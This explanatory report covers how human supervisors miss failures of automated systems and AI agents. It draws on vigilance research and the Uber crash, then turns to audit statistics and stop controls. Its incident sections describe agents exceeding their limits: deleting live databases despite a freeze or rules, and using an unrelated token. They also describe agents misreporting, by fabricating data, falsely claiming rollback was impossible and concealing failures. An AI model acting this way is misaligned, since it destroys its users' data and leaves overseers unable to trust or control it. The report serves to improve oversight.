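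Some laboratory misses may just be hasty key presses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it before they have finished looking. This kind of error probably applies more to permission prompts than to a supervisor who doesn't have to press anything.

Experts also miss more failures when failures are rare. Wolfe's group added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal work over many months. Radiologists also read the same 100 as a set. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, an article on HealthManagement.org, they missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% when reading the set. Wolfe suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half the errors in breast screening, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer.

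One kind of target can be much rarer than targets in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Agents also fail in many different ways. In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 daily actions were harmful, or 0.5%. If these were split evenly among ten kinds of failure, such as deleting the wrong table or emailing the wrong customer, each kind would make up only 0.05% of actions. A supervisor might become good at spotting the two or three familiar kinds and still miss most of the others.

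### Consistent automation gets less checking

A supervisor usually has other work to do, as did the participants in the classic experiment on automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

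For some participants, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with roughly four-fifths for those with the variable routine.

When participants had only the monitoring to do, they caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. The people who missed failures were therefore capable of seeing them, but had moved their attention to the steering and the fuel. That is sensible when a routine seems predictable, but it leaves people likely to miss a failure when the routine does. The constant-reliability condition also included a routine that was consistently poor, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. People may check a system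 less simply because its performance is predictable, even if it is poor.

A programmer who writes code on one screen while an agent works on another is in much the same position as these participants. Giving the programmer nothing else to do may not solve the problem, because Mackworth's observers had no other task and their detection still declined.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups. People with this bias follow a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and neither training nor instructions prevented this.

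### Watching gives a weaker grasp than doing

Even a supervisor who never looks away may understand less than someone doing the work. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the difficulty people have in taking over from automation, partly because they have lost situation awareness. "Out of the loop" here describes the person's state of mind, so the term also applies to supervisors who are on the loop.

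Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used a navigation task to test how well people take over when automation fails. An expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, handled varying amounts of the decision-making. When it failed and participants had to decide for themselves, those with low situation awareness took longer. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was working.

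Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing of information. A person who has to choose a route compares the options and remembers why some were worse, but someone watching a program choose can follow every step without doing either. The same thing probably happened to the ParallelPilot user who described giving up an internal representation of the code.

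This loss mostly harms the steps of the intervention chain that come after the supervisor has noticed something. Suppose an agent starts sending faulty invoices at one a second. A programmer who wrote the billing code recognises the problem in 20 seconds, while one who watched an agent write it needs three minutes. If both then press the same stop button, the second programmer's delay lets 160 more faulty invoices go out.

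### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge connected these difficulties in a single argument about industrial plants. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Designers automate the work they know how to specify, which is mostly the routine work.
2. The operator keeps the tasks that designers couldn't automate, and also has to monitor the automation.
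3. Skills and working knowledge fade without practice, and monitoring gives little practice.
4. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, so the case is likely to be unusual and to need more skill than routine work does.
5. Better automation therefore leaves the operator with less practice for harder cases.

Operators of a highly automated plant may therefore need more training than those who run a plant by hand. It is a mistake for a manager to cut the training budget because the plant hardly ever needs its operators.

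The third step needs the most evidence, and the experiments above support only part of it. Participants in the navigation task lost their grasp of a situation within one session. A pilot or programmer losing a skill over several years is a different effect, and showing it takes a much longer study.

The first and fourth steps of Bainbridge's argument don't fit AI agents as well as they fit a chemical plant in 1983. Coding agents now do difficult work as well as routine work, and many of their failures would be easy for a person to correct. Correcting Magentic-UI's estimate of the aquarium's youth price, for instance, only required someone to notice it and look up the price. The main problem with mistakes like this is noticing them. Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly when an agent breaks a system it built and nobody on the staff has worked on the code by hand.

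Bainbridge's third step applies to operators who once ran a plant manually and so have skills to lose. It doesn't cover people who start their careers supervising agents and may never acquire such skills.

### The extension to AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising an agent weakens the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision needs. They also argue that current designs make this worse, because users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each action is safe, whether the agent chose it well and what might follow from it.

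The studies they cite measured several narrower things:

- People who wrote essays with a language model showed lower connectivity between brain regions.
- Users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.
- Experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
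- Users preferred models that flattered them, and trusted those models more.

The slogan is an inference from these findings. Lower brain connectivity during essay writing could mean that people were making less effort, not that they had lost an ability. The developers' shortcuts show that they checked poorly, but not that they had once checked better. Mitchell and colleagues also cite programmers who say they find the work stultifying, which is good evidence of boredom but weaker evidence of lost skill. They describe no study that followed supervisors of agents for months and compared how many failures they caught at the beginning and the end.

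They also don't separate two possible causes of decline. If people lose skill because they no longer do the work, a programmer who codes by hand every morning could safely supervise agents every afternoon. If supervising itself causes the decline, the programmer would need to supervise on fewer afternoons. Bainbridge's argument supports the first explanation. The second is closer to the slogan but has less support, apart from the short-term decline that a break can reverse.

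Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they report no measurement of it. A tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads smoothly. The developer then uses such approvals to train the next model, which learns to write plans that are easy to skim, and supervisors examine these even less. This can happen without bad intentions if training counts approval as success. With a human on the loop, the equivalent signal would be that nobody interrupted, which is even weaker evidence of good work because the supervisor may not have been watching.

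A related risk is that an agent learns which failures its supervisor is likely to catch. The evidence cited for this is that agents sometimes conceal failure, for example by fabricating a file they couldn't obtain. An agent might also time its misbehaviour for moments when nobody is checking, but that is a further inference.

People may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and its supervisor has to keep track of many steps in real time. A stronger reason for doubt is that complacency has persisted among experts with years of practice, according to the review by Parasuraman and Manzey. People also need to find out about their mistakes to learn from them, and a supervisor who misses a failure may never hear of it.

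The slogan goes beyond the evidence, but a weaker claim is well supported. An organisation that asks people to watch reliable agents all day puts them in conditions in which people have missed failures since the 1940s.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and one operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its sensors first detected Herzberg, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

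| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her as an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
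| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle again, now fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay on emergency action begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car starts to slow down and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

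The car first detected Herzberg when she was about 110 metres away, but the alert sounded when she was less than four metres away. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The company relied on the operator to intervene during that second, but the car didn't signal when the delay began. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

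The intervention chain therefore failed at the first step, and only an operator watching the road could have made up for it. The Safety Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator had repeatedly looked at a personal phone that was streaming a television programme. The Board called this prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

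Streaming television is more than a lapse of attention, and the Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for lacking adequate ways to deal with complacency. Several months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom reviewed the video. The operator was alone at night on a familiar route, watching for a kind of event that almost never happened, in a car that usually drove without needing help. We can't tell from one crash how much each mechanism contributed.

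### Drivers and the systems that watch them

Millions of ordinary drivers now supervise partial automation, which steers and keeps a safe distance while they watch the road. Carmakers try to keep them attentive by monitoring them. Some systems detect whether the driver's hands are moving the steering wheel, and others use a camera to follow the head or eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a reminder and then stronger warnings.

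Drivers can learn to satisfy a system that monitors their attention without paying more attention. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, 14 people drove a Tesla for about a month. Over some 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings. As the weeks passed, the warnings escalated less often, but the drivers spent more time looking away or doing other things around the time of each warning, apparently because they had learned how long they could wait before responding.

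That study covered few people and only one carmaker's system, which monitored drivers' attention mainly through steering wheel movement. Nudging the wheel is less likely to work with a system that uses a camera. In the same year, however, the Institute rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

Eye monitoring can confirm that someone is looking at the right thing, but not that they have realised they need to act. In *Automation expectation mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-steering car on a test track for about half an hour, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, and 21 of the drivers (28%) crashed into the obstacle although they had been looking at it. Many had expected the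 car to avoid it.

Mitchell and colleagues propose similar monitoring for people who supervise agents. Software could flag a reviewer whose checks get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance. They also acknowledge that people may work to satisfy the measure instead of its purpose. The Tesla drivers did this. A reviewer who knows the software times each check can leave a window open for a minute without reading it.

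### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

Most of the remedies that researchers recommend for agents have some support from other settings. The table shows where that support comes from.

| Countermeasure | Problem it addresses | Evidence from elsewhere | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks and shorter watches | Declining attention | Clock test | Proposed |
| Planted failures | Misses of rare events | Laboratory searches | Anthropic used them to measure people, but their use as a remedy is only proposed |
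| Returning a task to the person for a while | Complacency | Flight simulation | Proposed |
| Sharing decisions with the person | Lost situation awareness | Navigation task | Some products ask users to review plans, but the effect on later failures is unknown |
| Regular unassisted work | Fading skill | Mostly Bainbridge's argument | Proposed |

**Breaks and rotation.** Mackworth's clock test suggests shifts of about half an hour. The Nuro engineer's agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. would need 14 such shifts, which few companies would staff for one agent. A supervisor who takes over also has to learn what the agent has been doing, whereas a fresh observer in the clock test needs no background to see a pointer skip. Frequent changes may therefore restore attention but reduce situation awareness. Longer shifts with short breaks might be a better compromise, particularly if the agent pauses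 during the breaks.

**Planted failures.** Airports already project false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, and tell the screener immediately afterwards that the image was false. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Only short bursts in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

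In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling the letter L. The T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either in one block or scattered throughout, helped the students find more of these Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

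The benefit didn't extend to a different target. In a second experiment, participants looked for a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os, and planting only Os had the reverse effect. In a third experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. Overall detection rose from 68% to about 76%, but eye tracking showed that participants didn't inspect more of the display. They looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently planted letter, which may explain why the benefit didn't carry over to the other letter.

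This is a serious limitation for agents. If a company plants commands that delete a database, its supervisors will probably get better at spotting deletions. But the company can't plant a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, and practice on deletions might even draw attention away from such failures.

Planting enough failures would also be difficult. The 50 planted targets in the first experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In the example with 50 harmful actions among 10,000, reaching 25% would take about 3,270 planted failures a day. Fewer might still help, but Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to targets seeming more common, so a handful a week probably wouldn't help much. Even a handful could be used to measure how often supervisors catch a failure, as Anthropic's swapped prompts were. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using the planted failures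 that supervisors miss to decide when someone needs a break, a different task or more training.

Planted failures may also be no more effective than simpler measures. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan.

Judging by the 1993 flight simulation, supervisors would stay more alert if a system's reliability varied, but customers wouldn't buy an agent that was deliberately made less reliable for part of the time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a more practical alternative, which was to return the engine monitoring task to participants for part of the time. They compared using a model with using the participant's performance to decide when to reallocate the task. Both methods improved how well people monitored the automation.

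A software team could do something similar by having each supervisor handle one task in ten without the agent. Nobody knows whether one in ten is enough, or whether an hour of manual coding makes someone watch an agent more carefully afterwards. The simulation involved three half-hour sessions and a gauge-watching task that people could take back instantly, which is much easier than taking over half-finished code.

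*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation, in which a person and a machine share tasks, as a way to keep operators involved. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose that supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what would change your mind?" before a risky step. They also suggest giving supervisors several actions to choose from instead of one to accept or reject. These measures require the active thought that participants in the navigation task lost.

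They also put the person back in the loop for those decisions, which takes time, so a company would have to reserve them for a few important steps. Users may resist even this limited use. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people like systems less when the design discourages over-reliance.

Bainbridge's argument directly implies that supervisors should regularly do the work unassisted to maintain their skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this so that an organisation doesn't end up with nobody who understands the work. Unlike a break, regular practice can't show results within an afternoon. A fair test would assign some supervisors to regular manual work and others to none, then compare how well they handle realistic failures after six months or a year. The comparison should include failures that the agent's own checks miss, since that is when a company most needs a skilled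 person.

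## How trust in an unattended system outruns the evidence

Breaks and practice help supervisors catch failures, but supervisors also choose how much to check, and they tend to check less the longer an agent works without trouble. Suppose an online shop has an agent that tidies its order records every night. In the first week, the owner reads every change. After a clean month, the owner skims the summary, and after three months opens it only when an error message arrives. Since the agent has never caused a problem, the owner lets it edit customer accounts too. In the tenth month, it merges the accounts of two customers with the same name. The owner finds out three weeks later, when one of them complains about receiving the other's parcels.

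Each of these decisions was reasonable, but the owner used the same run of successes to justify both less checking and wider access. Say the agent makes a mistake on 1% of nights throughout. At first the owner misses one mistake in ten, and a missed mistake costs $100, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $100, or 10 cents a night. Later the owner misses nine in ten, and each costs $10,000, so the expected loss is $90 a night, 900 times as much.

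There is evidence for the early steps of this sequence. Experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically about twice as often as new users, and people in flight simulations checked automation less when it behaved consistently. Nobody seems to have tracked the whole sequence in one group of users.

### Over-trust and under-trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the act of depending on the agent. A supervisor with too much work may rely on an agent, by leaving it alone, without trusting it.

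Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew didn't intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-trust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of what the system can do. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

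Someone over-trusts a system when they expect it to succeed more often than it does. A supervisor who correctly expects an agent to succeed 99% of the time doesn't over-trust it, even on a night when it fails.

Trust that is right on average can still be wrong for the task at hand. Lee and See call how well a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions *functional specificity*, and how well it follows changes over time *temporal specificity*. The shop owner may have judged the agent's work on order records correctly, but was wrong to extend that judgement to customer accounts, which the agent had never edited.

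People with a trusting temperament don't necessarily over-trust a system. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the failures of a consistently reliable system, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using, though Lee and See offer this only as a possibility to investigate.

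### What 300 clean nights show

A clean record rules out high failure rates, but it takes a long record to rule out low ones. If an agent fails on any given night with probability p, and the nights are independent, the chance of n clean nights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so:

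upper bound ≈ 3 / n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a formula for surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. After n cases without one, the upper 95% confidence bound on the risk is about 3 / n, an approximation that works well for n above 30. After 300 nights without a failure, the bound is 3 / 300, or 1% a night. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%.

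The 97% needs careful handling because 1% is the highest failure rate the record leaves plausible, not the most likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound can mislead when people use it to make further predictions. The alternative is to average over all the failure rates the agent might have. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, then after n clean nights the chance of at least one failure in the next m nights is m / (n + m + 1).

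| Assumption | Chance of a failure in the next 365 nights |
|---|---|
| The true rate is at the upper bound of 1% | 97% |
| All rates were equally likely before the 300 clean nights | 55% |
| As above, plus 1,000 clean nights from very similar agents | 22% |

The middle row is still rather pessimistic, since few people would deploy an agent if they thought it was as likely to fail half the time as one night in a thousand. But even in the bottom row, a failure is more likely than rolling a six, and most people probably feel safer than that with a system that has worked for 300 nights in a row.

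Combining several bounds also makes an estimate more pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If three agents each have 300 clean nights, each has a bound of 1%, and the bounds add up to 3%. But if all three ran on the same 300 nights, there were 300 nights without any failure, so the bound on at least one of them failing is still 1%.

### When the record no longer applies

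The formula assumes that tomorrow's run is like the runs in the record. Suppose the developer replaced the agent's model 60 nights ago, and the owner gave it access to customer accounts 10 nights ago. How much the 300 nights show then depends on which of them count. (With only ten nights the 3 / n shortcut is too rough, so the last row uses the exact formula.)

| Nights that count | Clean nights | Upper bound per night |
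|---|---|---|
| All of them | 300 | 1% |
| Only those with the current model | 60 | 5% |
| Only those with the current model and access | 10 | 26% |

Throwing out all the older nights is too strict, because a new version usually has a lot in common with the previous one. Nobody has a good rule for how much to discount them, but the discount should probably be larger when the task changes than when the model does. The older nights provide almost no evidence about an action the agent couldn't take before, such as deleting a customer.

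Many of the nights may also have been alike. Three hundred nights include about ten month-ends. If the agent has a fault that appears only when it closes the month's accounts, the owner has seen ten nights when it could have appeared, and the bound is again 26% per month-end.

### Failures that count as successes

A night with a mistake still looks clean if nobody finds it. If the supervisor's checks would reveal a failure with probability d, the bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean nights becomes 3 / (n × d). Participants in the Magentic-UI experiment caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%. A supervisor who caught failures at that rate would get a bound of 1.9% from 300 apparently clean nights. The bound would be 10% for a supervisor who caught one failure in ten, and a supervisor who never checked would have no bound.

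d differs between kinds of failure. If the agent deletes the shop's website, the owner will find out by morning even without checking, so an unchecked record is decent evidence about obvious failures. It is very weak evidence about subtle ones, such as a slightly wrong tax rate. The less the owner checks, the cleaner the record looks, which seems to justify checking even less.

Near misses go uncounted too. An agent might use a password without authorization on 50 nights and cause no harm, and all 50 nights would be recorded as successes.

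### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, set out to build a commercial app by giving plain-language instructions to Replit's coding agent. On the seventh day, SaaStr's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the vibe coding bill* reported that Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. Three and a half days of work had cost $607.70 on top of the subscription, and no budget or usage alerts were set. Lemkin compared this with $50,000 to $150,000 for hiring developers, and put the chance of getting a commercial-quality product at 50/50.

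Lemkin had come to trust the agent because it was fast and inexpensive and made visible progress, but none of these shows how an agent will treat live data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the eighth day he had seen the agent make unauthorised changes, overwrite code and invent data, but he still ended the day positive about it.

On the ninth day Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr reports that the agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning no changes at all, and had given instructions like this eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no means of enforcing it.

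By then the app contained real business records, but the agent's permissions hadn't changed, so it could do anything to those records that it could do to test data. SaaStr hadn't realised that the test and live versions shared one database.

Lemkin also seems to have believed the agent after the deletion, when it said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, although The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. The data turned out to be recoverable. Someone who has caught an agent inventing data has good reason to check its claims about backups against another source, but that is hard to remember in an emergency.

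Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduced. The company began giving each app separate test and live databases, and confined the agent to the test database by default. It also announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed both changes, but noted that a planning mode doesn't really enforce a freeze.

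### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering, and knows the infrastructure tool Terraform well enough to teach it. Terraform builds and deletes cloud servers and databases according to text files, and keeps a *state file* listing what it has built. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how Claude Code used it to delete the course platform on the night of 26 February 2026:

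1. Grigorev was moving another website to the cloud and, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, put it in the same Terraform setup as the course platform. Claude advised against this.
2. The state file was still on an old laptop. Without it, Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but it had already created some duplicates.
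3. Grigorev told Claude to identify the duplicates and delete only those. Claude reported that it was doing so.
4. Grigorev copied the old state file across for comparison. Without Grigorev noticing, Claude unpacked it and put it in place of the current one.
5. Claude then proposed the command "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to finish. This sounded logical, and Grigorev let it run.

The command deleted everything on the old list, including a database of two and a half years of students' work and the database's automatic backups. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

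Claude had earned some trust that evening by giving sound advice about keeping the projects apart and correctly explaining why Terraform was creating so much. Then the state file changed in step 4, and "terraform destroy", which would earlier have removed the duplicates, removed the company's infrastructure instead. The list of what Terraform was about to destroy would have shown the difference, but Grigorev had stopped reading those lists.

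Grigorev was at the keyboard throughout, so the agent was unattended only in the sense that nobody reviewed its commands before they ran, which if anything makes the case more troubling. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI especially when they work slightly outside their expertise, but this work was well within Grigorev's. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes the loss as the result of many small decisions that each sounded reasonable.

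The same problem arose with the backups, which involved no AI. Amazon's systems had made one every night at 2 a.m., and Grigorev had assumed they were safe without fully testing whether they could be restored. An automated job now restores the latest backup every night and runs a query on it. Grigorev also reviews every Terraform plan by hand and no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands.

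### The case for checking less

Grigorev's rule suits Terraform, but applying it to everything an agent does would waste a lot of time. Checking the agent's work for ten minutes a night would take the shop owner about 61 hours a year. If the agent fails on 1% of nights and the checks catch half of the failures, the owner would catch about two a year. If each would otherwise take two hours to fix, the checks would save about four hours a year.

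A check is worth its cost if

failure rate × chance the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

With these figures, a ten-minute check is worthwhile only if catching a failure saves more than 2,000 minutes of work, or about 33 hours. A badly reworded product description will never cause that much work, but a deleted customer database easily could. Many of an agent's actions are also reversible, because software teams already keep earlier versions of their code. Supervisors have limited attention, and checking harmless edits leaves less of it for dangerous commands. Human checks are also weaker than people tend to think. The testers refused fewer than 14 in 100 dangerous commands, so dropping some checks loses less than it seems to.

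Lemkin's company, SaaStr, eventually chose more autonomy. In July 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin wouldn't trust Replit with further projects. By 2026, SaaStr had put more than 12 live apps on Replit, and it credited two of them with saving roughly 70% of the hours people had spent on customer success and marketing (SaaStr, 2026). It gave these figures in an advertisement for classes taught by Replit and didn't mention how often the apps fail. The change isn't necessarily over-trust, because Replit had by then separated its test and live databases, which made the same amount of reliance less risky.

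### How large an audit has to be

A supervisor who can't check everything can still check a random sample. Suppose a company's agent settles 200 refund requests a week, and the company wants to be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 2% of them wrong. Turning the formula round gives the number of audited refunds, all of them correct, that this requires:

n ≈ 3 / 0.02 = 150

A clerk who audits 20 random refunds a week, at five minutes each, needs seven and a half weeks and 12.5 hours of work to audit 150. Checking all 1,500 refunds from those weeks would take 125 hours. If the clerk catches only 60% of wrong refunds, the sample has to grow from 150 to about 250. The clerk should therefore check the customer's order and the payment itself rather than the agent's summary, which may repeat the agent's mistake.

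An audit that allows no errors is hard to pass. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of handling 150 without an error. To pass 86% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.1%. The company could allow one error instead, but it would then need to check about 236 refunds. It should choose between the two rules before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to keep extending the audit until the agent passes.

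Random selection matters because supervisors tend to look at whatever seems odd, and the errors they haven't thought of are in the work that looks normal. But a random sample contains few rare actions. If 1% of requests lead the agent to close a customer's account, 150 audited requests will include an average of 1.5 closures, and there is a 22% chance they will include none. The company needs a separate audit for closures, and since there are only two a week, it might as well check all of them.

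### Wider permissions in stages, and hard limits

After the deletion, SaaStr recommended "gradual trust escalation", in which an agent starts with minimal permissions and gets more as it proves reliable. A refund agent might at first only read requests, then draft decisions for a person to approve, then pay refunds of up to $50 by itself, and later pay larger ones. Someone then at least has to decide when to widen access, instead of granting it because a dialog box offered it.

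Success at one stage is weak evidence about the next. Paying 150 small refunds correctly doesn't show how the agent will handle large ones. The drafting stage helps because a person can compare the agent's proposals with the right answer before the agent has any power to act on them. A careful company would also require the evidence to come from the current model and move the agent back a stage after a major update.

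Staff may never collect enough evidence to trust the system with rare actions. At two account closures a week, auditing 150 closures takes 75 weeks, and the developer will probably have replaced the model several times by then. Continuing to require approval for closures makes more sense and takes the staff a few minutes a week.

Hard limits cap the damage whether or not anyone has estimated the failure rate correctly. If the agent can't pay out more than $100 a night, failures on 1% of nights cost at most about $365 a year on average. The software has to enforce the limit. A spending alert, which Lemkin later advised others to set on day one, works only if someone reads it, and an instruction to the agent works only if the agent follows it.

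The software company PocketOS had relied on instructions to restrain its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026 the agent ran into a login problem during a routine task in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that the project's rules forbade destructive commands and that the company had created the token only to manage web addresses. But the token gave access to everything in the account.

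Crane blamed the hosting company, Railway, for not offering narrower tokens. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that Railway did offer them but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, confirmed with both companies that Railway had recovered the data.

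Delayed deletion is probably the least burdensome of these measures, since it takes none of the supervisor's time until something goes wrong. It works only if someone notices the problem before the delay runs out. A 48-hour delay would have been ample for Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, but far too short for the shop owner, who learned of the merged accounts after three weeks.

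## Pause and stop controls

A 48-hour delay on deletion gives a supervisor time to react, but most of an agent's actions have no such delay. Once the supervisor has noticed and understood a problem, preventing harm depends on the last two steps of the intervention chain, in which someone issues a stop and it takes effect in time. Stops range from briefly suspending the agent to switching off the computer, and each kind leaves the system in a different state.

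### Six ways to intervene

Suppose an agent is emailing 1,000 customers about a price change, and after 200 emails the supervisor sees that the price is wrong.

| Intervention | What it does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent and keeps its place in the list | The agent still has access and can carry on |
| Redirect | Gives the running agent the right price | Wrong emails go out until the agent reads the correction |
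| Stop after the current step | Lets the agent finish what it is doing, then halts it | The rest of the step still happens |
| Kill the process | Ends the program at once | There may be no record of whether email 201 went out |
| Revoke credentials | Makes the mail service refuse the agent's requests | The agent keeps running and may try another route |
| Reverse effects | Sends a correction to the first 200 customers | Those customers may already have acted on the wrong price |

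Redirecting disrupts the work least, and supervisors probably need it most often, since the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing context or a correction. But it can be slow. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. By default, a message sent during a run reaches the model at the next "model boundary", meaning the next time the program calls the model, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. Until then, OpenClaw doesn't abort tool calls that are already running. A correction would arrive about one email later if the agent sends each email with a separate call, but only after all 1,000 emails had been sent if the agent wrote a script to send them.

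Stopping after the current step has the same weakness, because a step can be one email or the whole mailing. This control is useful only if the designer keeps the steps small.

A pause may also end by itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines a pause as a suspension that lasts until some condition holds or, optionally, until a time limit runs out. With a time limit, the agent resumes even if the supervisor does nothing, so a supervisor who pauses it and goes to get a colleague may come back to find it working again.

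Tallam's design also marks the moment when an action takes effect outside the system. Until then, blocking the action is enough. Afterwards, the system has to compensate for it, for instance by refunding a charge or deleting a record. Rollback means returning to an earlier checkpoint and compensating for every action since. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so Tallam proposes sorting actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them, and requiring explicit authorisation for those it can't. The design comes from a software vendor, and nobody has yet tested it on a full live agent.

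### The three industrial stop categories

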